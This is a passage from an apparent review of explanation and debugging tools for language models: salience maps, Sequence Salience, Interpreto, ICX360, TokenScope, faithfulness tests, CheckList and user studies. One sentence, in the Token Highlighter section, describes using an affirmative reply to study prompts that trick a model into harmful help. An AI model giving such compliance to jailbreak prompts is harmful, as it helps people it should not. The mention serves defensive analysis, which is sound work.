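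The Conventions models may therefore be scoring general quality. But Hemenway and Wolfe measured errors only crudely, for example with a limited check of subject-verb agreement, and a single researcher decided which measurements matched the criteria. Wang and colleagues' edits make the crude measurements a more likely explanation, since correcting errors raised DeBERTa's overall marks by about one point on both of their datasets.

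Other researchers make the model give more detailed marks. Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach (2026) argue in *Through the Sentence Lens* that gradient-based explanations are often counterintuitive and that other methods are too complex for classrooms. They train models to score single sentences. Most of these models score language quality about as well as models that score the whole essay, while the results for content are better on prompts with shorter texts. In *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation*, Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues (2025) have language models score components of each writing trait, but these scores correlate only modestly with human scores.

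A model that gives separate marks for grammar and vocabulary may not judge the two separately. Huang and colleagues tested this in *Inside the Scorer* with 25 language models that had no special training for scoring. They used another model to damage good exam answers in one respect at a time, such as grammar, and measured how each kind of damage changed the scoring model's internal activity. They then artificially reversed that change while the model scored a damaged answer. If the model judged grammar separately, the grammar correction should have helped answers with bad grammar much more than the vocabulary correction did, but the advantage was only about 2% of the total effect.

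## Explaining generated text and debugging prompts

An essay-scoring model returns one number, which one salience map can explain. A model that generates an answer makes a separate prediction for every token, and each prediction could have its own map. A 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer form 100,000 pairs of a prompt token and an answer token. The answer adds another 4,950 pairs, because each of its tokens also depends on the answer tokens before it.

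This feedback makes it hard to trace an answer back to the prompt. Suppose a model writes "this dish contains eggs" and then "not recommended". The second phrase may depend mostly on the first, and the first on a line in the prompt. A map of "not recommended" would then highlight "this dish contains eggs" but barely highlight the line in the prompt.

LIT's view for generated text is called Sequence Salience. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a way to find which parts of a long prompt matter to a chosen part of the answer.

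### From a prompt to a heatmap

The tool works in five steps:

1. **Generate.** LIT sends the prompt to the model and receives an answer. The user can also type in a different answer, such as the one the model should have given.
2. **Tokenise.** LIT splits the prompt and answer into the model's tokens and groups these into words, sentences, lines or paragraphs.
3. **Choose a target.** The user clicks on the part of the answer to explain.
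4. **Calculate gradients.** The model reads the prompt and the answer without writing anything new. LIT takes the loss on the target tokens and calculates its gradient with respect to the embedding of every earlier token.
5. **Score and sum.** LIT turns each gradient into a score, using gradient norm or gradient times input, and adds up the scores in each segment. Darker segments have higher totals.

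If T is the set of target positions, x the prompt and yₜ the answer's token at position t, the loss in step 4 is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), for t in T.

Because the answer is fixed, the model doesn't have to generate it again, and a single calculation scores all the earlier tokens. But the map then leaves out any influence that passes through the earlier part of the answer. In the egg example, a change to the prompt could also change "this dish contains eggs".

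The target tokens also share one gradient. If a prompt token has the gradient (3, 0) for one target token and (−3, 0) for another, the two gradients cancel out, and the prompt token gets a score of zero although both target tokens depend on it. Selecting the target tokens one at a time would reveal both dependencies.

A developer who wants a different answer, such as "not recommended", can type it in, and the map estimates which parts of the prompt affect the model's probability of writing it.

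### Why long sentences look important

Adding up the scores favours long segments. Suppose a prompt contains a long background sentence and a short instruction:

| Segment | Tokens | Average score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background sentence | 40 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| "Never suggest eggs" | 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The background sentence would be darker and cover more of the screen, although the instruction's tokens have an average score more than seven times as high.

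Averaging would rank the instruction first, but it can hide a single important word. In another 40-token sentence, one word might score 0.6 and the other tokens 0.005 each. Its scores would sum to about 0.80 and average about 0.02, the same as for the background sentence. The user has to switch to the token view to tell the two apart.

Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may draw too much attention. Based on informal use, they think this is not a major problem, because punctuation and other short segments get low scores and the important segments are still easy to spot. But low scores for punctuation don't show whether long sentences score too high.

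### A quiche, two principles and a maths problem

The three cases in the Sequence Salience paper use Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. In the first, a developer is building a feature that recommends dishes from a menu. The prompt is "few-shot", meaning it includes a few worked examples, each with a diner's tastes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. For a diner who likes cheese but can't eat eggs, the model generates text that correctly lists eggs as an ingredient of quiche Lorraine but then describes the dish as "worth trying".

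The developer selects this recommendation, and the map strongly highlights the line in the second example that analyzes an onion soup. That analysis is correct that the diner dislikes onions, but the next line mistakenly recommends trying the soup anyway.

The map led the developer to the right part of the prompt, but it highlighted a correct line, and the developer still had to spot the error nearby. The developer could also have found the error by proofreading all three examples, so a map like this would save more time in a prompt with fifty. The map also doesn't prove that the onion soup example caused the bad advice. The developer corrected the example and reran the prompt, but the paper doesn't give the new answer.

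In the second case, the developer adds two principles to the prompt: write a brief analysis, and be clear about whether a dish suits someone with a dietary restriction. The model now answers "Not suitable for you". The map gives equally high scores to the second principle and to the analysis the model just wrote. This is consistent with the principle having worked, but the changed answer is stronger evidence. Removing each principle in turn would show whether the second was responsible, and running the corrected prompt without either would show whether the model needed them at all.

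The third case comes from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The model picks the right numbers for a calculation but gets the result wrong, and the map spreads its scores evenly over the earlier answers in the working. The developer suspects that GSM8K's calculation annotations are distracting the model and removes them. The new map's scores are concentrated on the numbers the calculation needs, but the result is still wrong. A map can suggest which numbers the model used but not whether it did the right arithmetic with them, so an improved map doesn't mean the problem is solved.

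Tenney and colleagues write that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and treat the scores as useful hints. Their cases fit this description, since each one depends on the model's answer after the edit. They do not measure how often the hints are right.

### Interpreto

Many of the later toolkits offer more methods than Sequence Salience. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library for language models in the Hugging Face format, from BERT to Llama 3.1. Its ten attribution methods score parts of the input, as a salience map does. Four, including LIME, change the input, and the other six use gradients. Users can score tokens, words or sentences. For generated text, they click on one output token to see its map.

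By default, the gradient methods multiply the gradient by the input, though users can turn this off. In the planted-shortcut tests with BERT, gradient times input did much worse than gradient norm, so the default is not always the best choice.

The library's other half looks for concepts, which are recurring patterns in the numbers inside a model:

1. It splits the model at a chosen layer, runs many texts through the first part and records the activations, the numbers that come out.
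2. It finds patterns in them, for example with k-means or with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few patterns at a time.
3. It labels each pattern, either by listing the words or texts that activate it most or by asking a language model for a description.
4. It estimates how much each pattern affects the output.

TCAV requires the user to name a concept first. Interpreto can find patterns that nobody thought of, but its labels may not be much help. When Poché and colleagues searched for 20 concepts in a small Qwen model using 100 news texts, the first ten labels included "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Entity References". They concede that if a concept makes no sense, there is no good way to tell whether the model, the pattern search or the label caused the problem.

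In one debugging example, an emotion classifier makes some wrong predictions even though its salience maps look plausible. The concepts give a useful clue by suggesting that the model confuses fear with sadness, but further checks show that the fault is in the labels, because two data sources number the emotions differently.

Poché and colleagues tested the code on more than 15 model architectures and on hand-built models for which they knew the right explanation. This is good evidence that the software works as intended, though it doesn't show which method is most faithful for a real model. Users can check this with the library's two faithfulness metrics. The paper warns against reading the output as a causal explanation, and recommends confirming it with edited inputs and tests on subsets of the data.

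### ICX360

ICX360, mainly from IBM Research, explains an answer in terms of the text supplied to the model, such as documents, examples and instructions. It combines three methods with different requirements (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025).

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, which removes or replaces parts of the input and measures how much the answer changes. This required solving two problems. The first is that LIME and similar methods need a number to explain, but the model returns text. If the model provides token probabilities, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the original answer. Otherwise, it compares each new answer with the original, for example using BERTScore, which measures similarity with BERT's embeddings.

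The second problem is the number of times the model has to run. An article of 40 sentences with 25 words each would take 1,000 runs if MExGen removed one word at a time. Instead, it can start with 40 runs, one for each sentence, then split only the three most important sentences into words. Testing the other 37 sentences and these 75 words takes another 112 runs, for a total of 152.

To test the scores, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed up to 20% of the tokens, starting with those ranked highest, and measured how much the output changed. It changed more with the rankings from MExGen's version of LIME than with those from the SHAP library's standard method for text in all five combinations of model and dataset, though some gaps were small (14.7 against 10.7 for one summarising model, 31.7 against 30.7 for another). A simpler method, which scores parts by removing them one at a time, also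 beat the SHAP method in three of the five.

Eighty-eight machine-learning practitioners also judged explanations of news summaries. Significantly more of them thought the explanations based on BERTScore reflected how the model wrote the summary than thought the same of those based on probabilities. In the automatic tests, however, probabilities had given the most reliable scores overall. The participants could only judge what looked right, so their preference is evidence that the BERTScore explanations were more plausible, but not that they were more faithful to the model.

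CELL, the second method, rewrites the prompt until the answer changes in a chosen way, such as contradicting the original answer. In one example, it replaced "way" with "price" in "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?", and the answer changed from "Airline" to "$1,099". The search took ten calls to the model. The new question has a different correct answer, so the example shows that the model's answer depends on the word "way", but it doesn't reveal a fault in the model.

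The third method, Token Highlighter, calculates gradient norms for a whole response, much like Sequence Salience, but averages the scores in each sentence instead of adding them. The response can be hypothetical. For example, to study prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help, the user can enter "Sure, I'd like to help you with this" and see which sentences in the prompt most affect the probability of that reply.

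### TokenScope

*TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) is for models that write code. It records the probability of each token the model chooses, the alternatives, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, and it falls to 0.33 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

High entropy can be harmless, as when a model is choosing between two equally good variable names. To see whether a choice matters, the user can replace the token and let the model continue from there. In one example, the user replaces "return" with "print" in a sorting function. Replacing a token directly tests how earlier output affects later output, which Sequence Salience only estimates.

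TokenScope can also combine its measurements over expressions, statements, lines or blocks of code, so a user can look for the least certain line in a function. The grouping works only for Python and may fail on unfinished code. LIT's original paper used a view of token probabilities during generation to study the cricket summary, although Esmaeili and Fard state that tools such as LIT don't show them. The ability to branch off from any token more clearly distinguishes TokenScope from LIT. The TokenScope paper doesn't test whether the tool helps people find bugs.

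| Method | Models | Access needed | Evidence in its paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence Salience | Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2; others with extra code | Gradients | Three illustrative cases |
| Interpreto | Hugging Face text models | The model itself, including activations for concepts | Software tests and hand-built models |
| MExGen (ICX360) | Hugging Face models, or models behind an API | Text; probabilities optional | Removal tests and a survey of 88 people |
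| CELL (ICX360) | Hugging Face models, or models behind an API | Text | One example in the toolkit paper |
| Token Highlighter (ICX360) | Hugging Face models | Gradients | One example in the toolkit paper |
| TokenScope | Hugging Face models that generate text from left to right | Probabilities and attention weights | A walk-through |

### Models available only through an API

MExGen and CELL are therefore the options for a commercial model that returns only text. ICX360 includes connectors for Hugging Face models and models served with vLLM, so other services may need a little extra code.

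Token probabilities allow finer comparisons, but Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their experiments because users can't get probabilities from them. A method by Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, needs even more access, and in practice requires running the model locally. It compares the probability of the answer given the full prompt with the average probability over all tokens that could fill one position, weighted by how likely each token is there. This avoids leaving a gap in the text, but the researchers tried it on only seven prompts.

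Without any toolkit, a user can remove part of a prompt, ask for several answers and count how many change. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes an example about workers completing a puzzle, in which the model originally answered "1" five times out of five:

| Part removed | New answers | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
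| Instruction to convert the units | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| Instruction to report a smaller value | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The first row shows that an unchanged answer doesn't prove the removed text was unimportant. The answer can't be calculated without the puzzle's size and the speeds, yet four answers stayed the same because the model fell back on a small, generic number of hours. The original answer could still have depended on those figures. Five answers are also a very small sample. By the Wilson formula, zero changes out of five is compatible with a true change rate of up to 43%.

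Researchers can also study an open model in place of the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues tested this with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed one sentence at a time and measured how the balance between "yes" and "no" shifted. For a typical pair of models, one model's predictions explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences on one model explained only 45% of the variation in the effects on the other. When they removed single words instead, the second figure fell to 17%. Two models can therefore agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text.

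Qwen 2.5 14B worked better as a substitute for GPT-4o when one sentence strongly supported the answer. In the third of the questions where a single sentence gave the strongest support, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence by word overlap would have been right 63% of the time, and choosing at random 29%. On the other questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time.

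The user could also ask the model what it relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes how to check such statements against each source's actual influence. The score is the average of how often the model names the sources that influenced it and how often it leaves out those that didn't. If two of ten sources mattered, a model that replied "none" would be right about eight of them but would score only 0.5, the same as guessing.

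### Do the scores predict the effect of removing text?

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) ran the most relevant test of Sequence Salience's approach in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarise articles and answer questions about documents, then used two checks to evaluate several ways of scoring how much each part of the text influenced the response. The first check removes the five highest-scoring parts and measures how far the log-probability of the original response falls. For example, a drop in probability from 0.5 to 0.05 is a fall of 2.3 in log-probability. The second check removes random sets of parts and tests whether the scores predict which removals lower the log-probability most.

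One of the methods added up gradient norms over each part of the text, much like Sequence Salience but with a slightly different norm. Both this method and average attention did consistently worse than methods that learn from actual removals. The best results came from removing many random combinations of parts for each answer, and from AT2, the researchers' own method, which learns in advance how much weight to give each attention head. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs per model, but after that it takes less time than one more run. Since AT2 learns to predict removals, a test based on removals suits it particularly well, though the researchers used new examples for the test.

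Sequence Salience's developers cite Bastings and colleagues, who recommend gradient norm as a default, but that advice comes from tests on classifiers and may not hold for a model that writes text.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in one common way of comparing attribution methods. The comparison keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so methods that give higher scores keep more words. On film reviews, random scoring kept about 80 words while most of the gradient methods kept about 20, which made random scoring look more faithful than it was.

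After correcting for this, Huang and Chan compared nine sets of scores, including random ones, on Llama and Mistral models and five datasets, two of which required free text. No method was best throughout. One test kept the important words and measured how well this preserved the output. Every method beat random scores on average, but most did so only when more than half of the words remained. Another test removed the important words to change the output, and there three methods averaged slightly below random on one model and two did on the other.

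How text is removed can matter as much as the explanation method. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty text. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72, so those two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the effect. If the other words are replaced with unrelated ones instead, the two words preserve only 39%.

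They repeated this comparison with seven language models on four classification tasks, using 50 random selections of the same number of tokens for each explanation. With deletion, the explanation did worse than more than half of the random selections in 18 of 56 cases, 14 of which involved gradients. In several of these cases, the share was very close to half. For one Llama model on textual entailment, attention did better than 86% of the random selections with deletion but only 43% with replacement words.

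Comparing against random steps also changed the conclusions about reasoning that models write out before answering. A standard score rates the important steps by how much damage removing them does. It disagreed with the random comparison in 44% of cases, nearly always by being more favourable. Removing almost any steps does damage, so a large effect alone doesn't show that the removed steps were important.

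Some methods try to trace influence through the earlier output instead of explaining each part of an answer separately. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) connects these influences in a graph. On two question-answering datasets, adding the graph to five existing methods improved the results in all 40 sentence-deletion tests, by 11% on average. This is encouraging for long answers, but the gain is relative to the existing methods, some of which may have performed poorly.

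## Whether people find more failures with these tools

Even a faithful explanation does not help a developer who misreads it. It is easy to confuse three claims about a debugging tool: that it can display a failure, that people find more failures with it than without it, and that their models improve as a result.

By demonstrating their own tool, developers can show only that it can display a failure. Tenney and colleagues showed that LIT can display a gender gap in coreference, but they knew the tool well and used a dataset that other researchers had designed to reveal such gaps. To show that LIT helps people find more failures, researchers would have to give it to some people and not to others, then count the real failures each group found. To show that it improves models, they would also have to track the repairs that followed.

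Automatic evaluations have the same limit. *ProbeLLM* (2026) presents a program that searches for questions a language model gets wrong and groups the failures into clusters. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86), which the paper treats as evidence that the number of clusters measures the variety of failures. But more errors would probably produce more clusters anyway, and the correlation doesn't show whether a developer could use the clusters.

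### CheckList's matrix of tests

The best evidence that a tool helps people find more failures comes from CheckList, a free testing tool for language models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) based CheckList on the software engineering practice of testing what a program does without looking at its code.

CheckList users write new tests instead of searching an existing test set. They work through a matrix with a row for each capability and a column for each type of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference, logic, and understanding who did what to whom. There are three types of test:

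- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, such as "This was a good flight."
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a place name, and requires the answer to stay the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests apply the two expectations for edited inputs, so they work on texts that nobody has labelled.

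Users can produce many examples from one template, such as `I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}`. Five negations, four verbs and ten things would give 200 sentences. RoBERTa helps by generating suggestions for the gaps. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions are "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the user sorts into positive and negative.

### Bugs in commercial and research models

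Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table shows the percentage of examples each model failed.

| Test and example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear opinion: "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Place name changed, such as "Cuba" to "Canada" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
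| Negative phrase added: "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Changed opinion: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |

A LIT user who checked only the film reviews containing "not" could miss a fault in how BERT handles negation. BERT was 91.5% accurate on the film reviews that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the airline sentences with the negation at the end. The change of subject can't fully explain this, because BERT made no mistakes on simple airline sentences with a clear opinion.

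The researchers also tested models on two other tasks. One was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. BERT and RoBERTa were about 91% accurate on the standard test, better than people. But when the only difference between two questions was that one had "before" where the other had "after", BERT wrongly called them duplicates 98% of the time and RoBERTa did so 34% of the time.

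The third task was answering questions about a short text. Given "John is not a doctor, Mary is", a larger BERT model had to identify the doctor. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the woman was the doctor, but wrongly chose the woman 3.2% of the time when the man was. For "secretary", it wrongly chose the woman more often than the man.

These figures describe models from 2019 and 2020 and are not estimates of how often the models failed in ordinary use. For sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates. Hundreds of sentences from one template are also weaker evidence than hundreds written independently, because a single odd phrase in the template can affect them all. Invariance failures also need checking by hand, because the AEON study found that many of them are false alarms.

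### The CheckList user studies

The researchers also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service. The team already had its own tests for negation and emojis, and had repeatedly fixed bugs that customers reported. Using CheckList, the team thought of about 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. This shows that CheckList was useful to experienced testers, but not how many bugs they would have found in five hours without it. Ribeiro also worked at Microsoft, and the researchers helped write the tests.

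A second study had a comparison group. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people with experience in language processing, 8 from industry and 10 from universities, and gave them two hours to test BERT on the Quora questions. They split the participants into three groups of six: one got no help, one got a short description of each capability, and one got the descriptions and the template tools. All three groups wrote only minimum functionality tests.

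| Average per participant | No help | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher for severity, out of 5 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the list and templates wrote more than twice as many tests as those without help and found almost three times as many bugs. The difference of 4.0 bugs is large compared with the reported variation within the groups, which was between 0.9 and 1.7.

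The list of capabilities seems to account for 3.3 of the 4.0 extra bugs, and the remaining 0.7 could easily be due to chance in groups of six. A team that uses LIT or GEval could therefore get much of CheckList's benefit by working from the same kind of list. Templates may still matter for reliability, because a failure on 198 sentences is harder to dismiss than a failure on five.

The count has some weaknesses. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, though another person who re-rated them got nearly the same totals. A "bug" was a test with a serious failure, so two tests that revealed the same fault counted twice. BERT also failed so many simple tests on this task that bugs were easy to find, and the gain might be smaller with a model that rarely fails such tests.

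### Ten experts and one error category

LIT users, unlike CheckList users, who start with a capability, often start with a list of errors and try to work out what the errors have in common. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (*Errudite*, 2019) studied ten people doing this, all of whom had built question-answering models. Each spent 90 minutes with Errudite, a tool that uses exact queries to define groups of examples, such as all questions longer than 20 tokens.

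The participants first tried to reproduce error categories from an earlier paper on BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers questions by picking a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. One category was "imprecise answer boundaries". One participant counted answers that were off by at most two tokens at either end, which covered 22.1% of BiDAF's errors. Another counted answers that overlapped heavily with the correct one, which covered 13.8%. Across all ten participants, the share ranged from 13.8% to 45.2%. Yet they rated the accuracy of their own versions 4.8 out of 5 on average.

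Four participants also suspected that BiDAF was easily distracted by another name, date or number of the right type, such as the wrong person's name. This description fitted 192 errors, but the model still gave exactly the right answer 79% of the time when such a distractor was present, compared with 80% for all questions whose answer was a name, date or number. The participants who had believed the idea rejected or revised it after counting the correct answers too. The 80% includes questions with distractors, so a comparison with paragraphs that had no distractor would be cleaner.

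Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answer with a "#" in all 192 cases, and BiDAF got 91 of them right. They conclude that distractors cause some of the errors. However, removing the wrong answer the model chose makes the correct one more likely, whatever caused the error. Making the same replacement for other kinds of error would have shown how much of the improvement was due to this effect.

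The participants reported 2.1 findings each on average and rated Errudite 4.9 out of 5 for making them easier to discover. The study had no comparison group working without the tool, so it can't show whether Errudite helped them find more.

### Data scientists who misread explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes from census data. Six used charts from a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input. The other five used SHAP.

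The researchers built six common problems into the task and asked a question about each. Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but they noticed only 2.5 of the six on average. For example, the researchers had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four people noticed that something was wrong. One of the others commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

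Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, showing about half of them charts in which the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Those who saw these charts had less confidence in the model, but they considered it about as ready for use as the others did. Very few people in either group fully understood the charts. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis in the explanation of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model.

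Neither study had a group without explanations, so they don't show that the charts made people worse at finding problems. Both studies also used tables of data instead of text, but LIT users could easily make similar mistakes, for example by assuming that a dark word on a gradient-norm map supports the label.

More training might help, though a single lesson probably would not. Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023), in *From Discovery to Adoption*, studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company, and showed early design ideas to seven. Several of the researchers had developed LIT. The practitioners had very different tasks but nearly the same difficulties, such as deciding what question to ask and working with colleagues who followed different practices. According to the paper, even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular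 help while they worked. The study did not measure how many failures people found.

### Convincing slices that mislead

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether automatically discovered slices lead people to correct conclusions. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photos and described where they thought an object-detection model did badly, for example on "broccoli on pizza". Some groups came from two slice-finding programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, and the rest were random selections of the model's errors.

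The researchers then collected more photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photos of the same object in general. They found enough photos for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

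Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. Even with Domino, about one description in four was wrong. All three students who saw the same slice gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from the two programs.

Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for the two programs overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs look for errors. Suppose a text classifier is 80% accurate on sarcastic reviews and 80% accurate on everything else. If a program selects 15 sarcastic reviews that the classifier got wrong and 5 that it got right, the slice will be entirely sarcastic and only 25% accurate. A user would naturally blame sarcasm, even though the classifier is just as accurate on sarcastic reviews as on others.

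The students could not search for photos beyond the fixed sets they were shown, and several said they wanted more examples. LIT users can search the whole dataset, so they might do better. The check was imprecise for some descriptions, because the researchers accepted as few as 15 matching photos. If a model gets 9 out of 15 right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 36% to 80%.

### Studies with large language models

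There is still little research on people who diagnose large language models. In *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis from Delft, Beekman (2026) observed eight practitioners using a prototype that combined evaluation scores with explanations. All of them began with an ordinary evaluation before investigating further, and they compared several examples, metrics and explanations. But they had trouble working out what the explanations meant and what to do next, much like the data scientists in 2020. Beekman studied how the practitioners worked, so the thesis doesn't show whether the prototype helped them find more failures.

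*CLEAR* (2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to write reports on recurring errors. Its user study includes questions about how much developers trust the reports. Trust is a poor measure of how many findings are correct, because people can trust a wrong report.

There seems to be no controlled study of LIT, and the papers on GEval and EXPATS rely on their developers' own cases. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) tested a different diagnostic tool, using a design that a study of LIT could copy. Each of 21 developers chose repairs for four faults from real software projects, two with the tool's report and two without, and the researchers knew the correct repair for each fault. Developers without the report were right in 24 of 42 cases, so the task was hard enough for a good tool to make a difference. Those faults were in how a model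 was built, but a study of LIT could plant faults that affect certain inputs and compare LIT with a plain table of errors.

### Do the models get better?

There is even less evidence on whether these tools lead to better models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, argues that researchers should judge explanation methods by whether they lead to practical decisions and repairs. Tenney, first author on the LIT paper, is a co-author.

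GEval's one clear success is the repair of the quotation marks, which improved a translation system's score. Its developers were working on their own system, so this doesn't show how often other users would make similar repairs. They also retrained a tweet classifier, but that is much weaker evidence. The Microsoft team planned to fix the bugs it found with CheckList, but Ribeiro and colleagues don't report results for a repaired model.

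A fair test of a repair would use different wording from the original test, because a model trained on hundreds of sentences like "The food is not poor" may learn that pattern and still fail on "The food was hardly terrible". It would also check whether the repair had made the model worse at something else.

### Confirmation bias and fresh data

Open-ended exploration encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A user who suspects a cause can usually find a few errors that fit. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) warns that people who read only errors may blame a feature that is just as common in correct answers. For example, if 30 out of 40 misclassified reviews (75%) contain an actor's name, names may look like the cause, but there is no link if 75% of the correctly classified reviews also contain one.

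In LIT, the user can avoid this mistake by searching for all reviews with an actor's name before checking which ones the model got wrong. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that tools should show people examples that contradict their idea. If someone suspects a problem with names, these would be reviews with names that the model classified correctly and reviews without names that it got wrong.

The user should then write down the expected drop in accuracy and test the idea on fresh examples, as with any slice chosen after seeing the scores. If accuracy is normally 80%, 24 correct answers out of 40 would be fairly good evidence of a problem, because the Wilson interval runs from 45% to 74%. With 9 out of 15, accuracy would also be 60%, but the interval would just include 80%.

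The new examples can serve as a fresh test only once. If the user reads the errors and then changes the idea from "actors' names" to "foreign actors' names", testing the revised idea requires another set of examples. It therefore makes sense to divide the spare data into several batches before exploring.
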